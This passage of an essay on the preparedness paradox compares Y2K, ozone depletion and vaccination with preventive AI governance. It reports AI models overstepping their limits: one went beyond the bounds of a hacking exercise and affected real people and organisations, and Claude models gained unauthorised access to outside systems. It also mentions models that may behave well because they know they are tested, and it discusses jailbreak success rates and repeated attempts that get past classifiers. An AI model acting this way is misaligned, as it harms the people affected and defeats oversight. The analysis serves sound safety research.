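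Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who led Deloitte's international work on the bug, has argued against that view, including in a 2019 Guardian article. He says engineers found real date faults in large numbers of systems and prevented tens of thousands of failures by fixing them.

Faults that engineers missed or found too late support this. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued over tills that crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000. In the last days of 1999, thousands of British card machines stopped working because their software checked dates a few days ahead. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months in 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. As with the illegal CFC-11 production described earlier, harm appeared where the protection had a gap. These cases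 show that the fault was real, but not that it would have brought down power grids or banks.

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, made the best-known case on the other side in a 2005 paper on what he called the Y2K scare. He pointed out that some countries had started late and spent little, yet also had few failures. Italy, Russia and South Korea are the usual examples. Many small businesses and schools in richer countries had also done little, and they had no wave of breakdowns.

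This comparison can test a claim of prevention in a way that studying one well-prepared country can't, because a real threat and a false alarm would both probably do little harm there. A country that did nothing should suffer if the threat is real. In the invented example, an observer who sees no harm in a country that took no precautions would this time be right to lower the estimated chance that the threat was real to 17 percent. A second such country would bring the figure below 4 percent.

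The arithmetic holds only if the countries that spent little were as exposed as the others and nobody else protected them, and both conditions are doubtful. Some of these countries depended less on computers. Many of their organisations used software from the same large suppliers as everyone else, so a repair made for American customers also protected Italian ones. Late starters could copy methods that others had worked out and skip checks that had found nothing elsewhere. National spending figures are also unreliable, because some firms recorded the work as ordinary upgrades. Small failures that staff fixed in a morning were rarely counted.

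Still, Quiggin's evidence weighs heavily against the forecasts of general collapse and suggests that much of the most expensive checking in rich countries achieved little. It has less bearing on whether a bank that found a date fault in its own payment system needed to repair it. Thomas could be right about the faults and Quiggin about the excess spending. To separate necessary repairs from excess spending, researchers would need records of what similar organisations fixed and what then failed, but few had a reason to keep such records once the date had passed.

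Healy and Malhotra could estimate the damage that preparedness prevented because a levee protects one county and leaves another exposed. No such comparison is possible for ozone. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere within a few years of release, so countries that cut their emissions had the same chlorine overhead as countries that did not.

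## The argument applied to AI governance

Preventive AI governance consists of laws, commitments, tests and safeguards that aim to stop serious harm from AI before it occurs. Some of its supporters expect it to run into the preparedness paradox. Their argument has four steps:

1. Safeguards prevent a serious harm, which would also have been the clearest proof of the danger.
2. People see that nothing has gone wrong and assume that this is how things would be without the safeguards.
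3. Support for the safeguards falls, and governments or companies weaken them.
4. The danger, which never went away, returns.

The voter studies and the memory of the Year 2000 bug give some support to the idea that people discount a harm they never saw, but they don't show that people then dismantle the protection. Vaccination provides better evidence that they do. Whooping cough had become uncommon in Britain by 1974, when doctors reported suspected brain damage in some vaccinated children. Within a few years the share of children vaccinated fell from about 80 percent to about 30 percent, and large epidemics followed. Parents who had never seen the disease probably found the reported side effects more frightening than the illness, though the decline began only after the scare about the vaccine.

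Ozone is a poor example of the later steps. Governments kept tightening the Montreal Protocol while most people noticed nothing, and the manufacturers who illegally produced CFC-11 did so to save money, not because the public had stopped believing in the danger. One likely reason is that factories gain little by switching back once they have moved to other chemicals. AI safeguards, by contrast, cost money and annoy customers for as long as they run, and a company can remove one in a day. The argument may therefore apply more strongly to AI than to ozone, but the ozone history can't be the evidence for that.

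### How ozone enters the AI debate

The argument appears mostly in informal writing by people who worry about AI. They compare the ozone layer and the Year 2000 bug with today's chatbots, which usually refuse to explain how to build a bomb. They argue that chatbots refuse because developers trained them to, though some people take the refusals as a sign that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, was never very hard. On this view, people who work on AI safety should tell the public what the risk was, what they did about it and what would have happened otherwise.

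The last part is difficult because an AI company that describes the disaster it averted is judging its own work, and the story also advertises how powerful its products are. In Hartmann's Malawi study, a researcher with nothing to sell told voters that preparation had worked. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026), a column by an Anglican priest who used to work in newspapers, already accuses the industry of spreading frightening stories to attract investment.

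*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses ozone to make a related point about the period before anyone acts. It quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who wrote that early research on the ozone layer and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it. Scientists wanted to prevent the damage but could not prove it was coming. Casper and colleagues think AI researchers are in the same position. They cite a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI bill because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

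A legislator who sees no harm can't tell from that alone whether the danger is still to come, whether safeguards are preventing it or whether it doesn't exist. Casper and colleagues therefore want rules that produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they may do it. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing a ban but makes it more urgent to require developers to register large models, document risks and report incidents. Companies may not keep such records voluntarily, because lawyers advise them that written warnings can be used against them in court. These requirements would produce the kind of records that were missing after the Year 2000 repairs.

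Historically, the comparison Casper and colleagues make fits the aerosol bans of 1978 better than the Montreal Protocol, which came after the discovery of the ozone hole. Casper and colleagues, like those who make the argument informally, draw on the story of scientists whose warning proved right, not on Newman's simulations.

### The record of failed warnings

Critics of AI warnings cite their own precedents. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964, for example, the New Republic announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts fear of AI at the end of a similar series that includes nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation.

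The American political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, also objects to how people phrase these warnings. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that the world was heading for a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Because he allowed for no other outcome, he lost credibility as the years passed. People who now give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade have been "more cagey", in Mueller's words, because they can claim to have been 90 percent right if humanity survives.

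Mueller is correct that survival would hardly test such a forecast. Suppose an observer is equally inclined to believe someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 0.1 percent. After a decade without catastrophe, the chance that the first forecaster had it right is

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

The observer ends up believing almost what they believed at the start, but the same is true of any forecast of an unlikely event, including honest ones. A surgeon who gives an operation a 10 percent risk of death hasn't made a mistake when the patient lives. Checking the surgeon's estimate requires looking at many patients, and the critics' lists are a rough attempt to do this for predictions of doom. If ten unrelated warnings each had a true 10 percent chance of coming true, the chance that none would come true is about 35 percent. With thirty warnings, it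 is about 4 percent. A long enough list therefore does count against people who give 10 percent warnings, although it counts much less against a particular warning that has its own evidence.

The lists also mix false alarms with dangers that people worked to reduce. Plant breeders such as Norman Borlaug developed the high-yield wheat that helped avert famine in South Asia. Mueller himself approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If restraint helped prevent nuclear war, then Morgenthau was wrong that nothing could be done but may have been right about the danger. Mueller has argued elsewhere that the great powers did not want another world war anyway. That claim is about a counterfactual and needs evidence beyond the fact that no war happened.

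Pitcher's column shows how easily a prevented disaster can be confused with a false alarm. It lists the Year 2000 bug, which Pitcher worked on in the British government, among the technology scares that came to nothing, then explains that nothing happened "because we were on top of it".

Another difficulty applies only to warnings of extinction. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) imagines two civilisations, one that invests in deflecting asteroids and one that ignores them. Each will consider its policy a success for as long as it survives, because an impact would leave nobody in the careless civilisation to recognise the mistake. No list of extinction warnings can therefore include one that came true. The absence of fulfilled warnings should give us little comfort, but this is no reason to believe any particular warning. It also doesn't excuse failed predictions of famine, since a famine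 would have left plenty of witnesses.

The critics' best evidence comes from precautions that nobody took. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Developers carried on, and about two years later *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, a critic's newsletter, observed that "nothing bad happened either". Like the quiet outcome in countries that spent little on the Year 2000 bug, this is real evidence against anyone who thought disaster was likely within those two years. It is much weaker evidence about later and stronger systems, which were the letter's main concern. Developers also kept their other safeguards, so those years can't show what would have happened with none.

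### An easy problem, and the cost of caution

Another objection is that ozone was an unusually easy problem. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes could give their customers the same refrigeration and foam without the harm. With AI, customers often want the ability that makes a model dangerous. A model that can find flaws in software is useful both to people who repair it and to people who break into it, and no obvious replacement serves only the first group. AI models are also much easier to copy than chemical plants.

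The ozone case looks easy partly because of hindsight, since Dugoua found that the search for CFC substitutes took off only after the treaty. Even so, the differences between ozone and AI are large and give good reason to doubt that an AI treaty would go as smoothly. They have little bearing on whether people would recognise a success. If anything, a safeguard that takes away something customers want will face more pressure from people with a reason to believe it was pointless.

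Needless precautions can do harm that is as hard to see as a prevented disaster. If delaying an AI system prevents the discovery of a medicine, the patients who would have taken it don't know that they missed anything. Critics of regulation often cite nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how Germany's power stations would have operated if the country had not decided to close its reactors. They concluded that the extra coal and gas burned in the reactors' place caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Like Newman's study, theirs depends on a model of a world in which the precaution was never taken.

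The objection is fair.­

Anyone who claims credit for preventing AI disasters must also accept blame for any benefits lost as a result, and both claims require evidence about what would have happened without the intervention.

### Naming the mechanism

Someone who claims to have prevented a harm can answer Mueller only by stating how the harm would have occurred, where the safeguard blocks it, and what they would expect to happen where the safeguard is missing. Researchers can test each of these claims separately, and any of them can prove false even if the harm never occurs.

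The ozone case passes because laboratory work, research flights and the illegal CFC-11 emissions each tested a different part of it. The man who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away fails because he can't describe how snapping would stop them.

Claims that AI prevention worked differ in how well they can be tested. "Our safety culture averted a catastrophe" doesn't specify how the catastrophe would have happened, and no evidence could refute it. "Our filters stop beginners from getting instructions for a biological weapon" is a much better claim, because researchers can check whether the filters stop such requests and whether beginners with an unfiltered model get further than beginners with a search engine. If they get no further, the filters may not be preventing anything, even if they block every such request.

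### Why the risk was low in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the developer of the Claude models assesses the danger from its own systems, separates the possible reasons for safety roughly as a claim of prevention should. On misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, it argues separately that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the harm. The company is less confident about the worst case, a model with hidden bad aims in all situations, and calls it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would then prevent catastrophe.

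Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the assessment for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

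If they are right, prevention deserves little credit for the absence of catastrophe up to July. That period resembles the 1950s, when CFCs did little damage because the air held so little chlorine. Safety workers would be wrong to claim the credit, and critics would be wrong to treat the absence of catastrophe as proof that stronger models will be safe.

Limited ability also provides less protection as models improve. For its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access to company data and considered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

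### Tests with and without safeguards

Chipperfield's team ran the same atmospheric model twice and changed only the chlorine and bromine. AI developers can make a similar comparison by giving a model the same tasks with and without a safeguard.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model with and without a safeguard, a pair of separate programs called classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. They tried 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The success rate was 86 percent without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. The test also measured some of the safeguard's drawbacks. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing costs by about 24 percent.

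This is good evidence that the safeguard does what its designers intended. To get from there to harm prevented in society, one would need something like

H = N × s × u × d

where N is the number of people who try to use the model for serious harm, s is the share who get past the safeguards, u is the share of those for whom the answer makes the difference, and d is the average damage each of them then does. The test measures only s. Cutting s from 0.86 to 0.044 removes about 95 percent of H if nothing else changes, but nobody knows what H was to begin with. If almost no one tries, or if the answers add nothing to a good library, the safeguard removes 95 percent of very little.

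An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt has a 4.4 percent chance of success, at least one of fifty independent attempts would succeed about 90 percent of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, but the per-prompt rate still overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying. An attacker can also turn to another company's model. Alignment training is hard to evaluate for a different reason. It can't be turned off in a finished model, so developers would have to train a second model without it for comparison, and that model might differ in other ways.

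Often, evidence exists for only one side of the comparison between outcomes with and without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards disabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, and affected real people and organisations. Because the safeguards were off in all 43 runs, the result can't show how much they would have helped.

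An accidental gap in protection sometimes allows a comparison between outcomes with and without it. A security commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and that it raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk. Monitoring stations detected the illegal CFC-11, but no comparable system monitors chatbot misuse worldwide, so an absence of reported misuse during those eleven months could mean either that nobody attempted it or that it went undetected.

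### How AI differs from ozone

Researchers understand some routes from AI to harm quite well, such as a criminal using a model to break into computers. For the largest feared harms, in which AI systems escape human control, the route depends on the goals and capabilities of future systems. No equation links computing power to danger the way chemistry links chlorine to ozone loss.

The cause is also harder to measure for AI than for ozone depletion. Anyone with the right instrument can measure chlorine in parts per billion and get the same answer. AI researchers rely on tests that become too easy as models improve, and misalignment has no unit of measurement. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limit of its own assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Measuring chlorine doesn't change how it reacts, whereas a model that behaves well because it knows it is being watched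 would make the measurement wrong in the case that matters most.

Ozone modellers could start from a growth rate for CFC production and argue about whether 3 percent was too high, but AI has no agreed baseline. Companies would have trained chatbots to follow instructions and avoid insulting customers even if nobody had worried about catastrophe, because people pay for that. Murdoch and Sandler likewise questioned whether countries that cut CFCs out of self-interest would have done so anyway. An estimate of what AI governance prevented would have to remove only the safeguards that companies would not otherwise have adopted, and nobody has a good way to tell which those are.

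The ozone and AI cases are most alike in that both have produced early damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during testing. These incidents are direct evidence of one kind of danger, though not of extinction. However, independent scientists found the ozone hole, while Anthropic found these incidents by searching its own records. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four.
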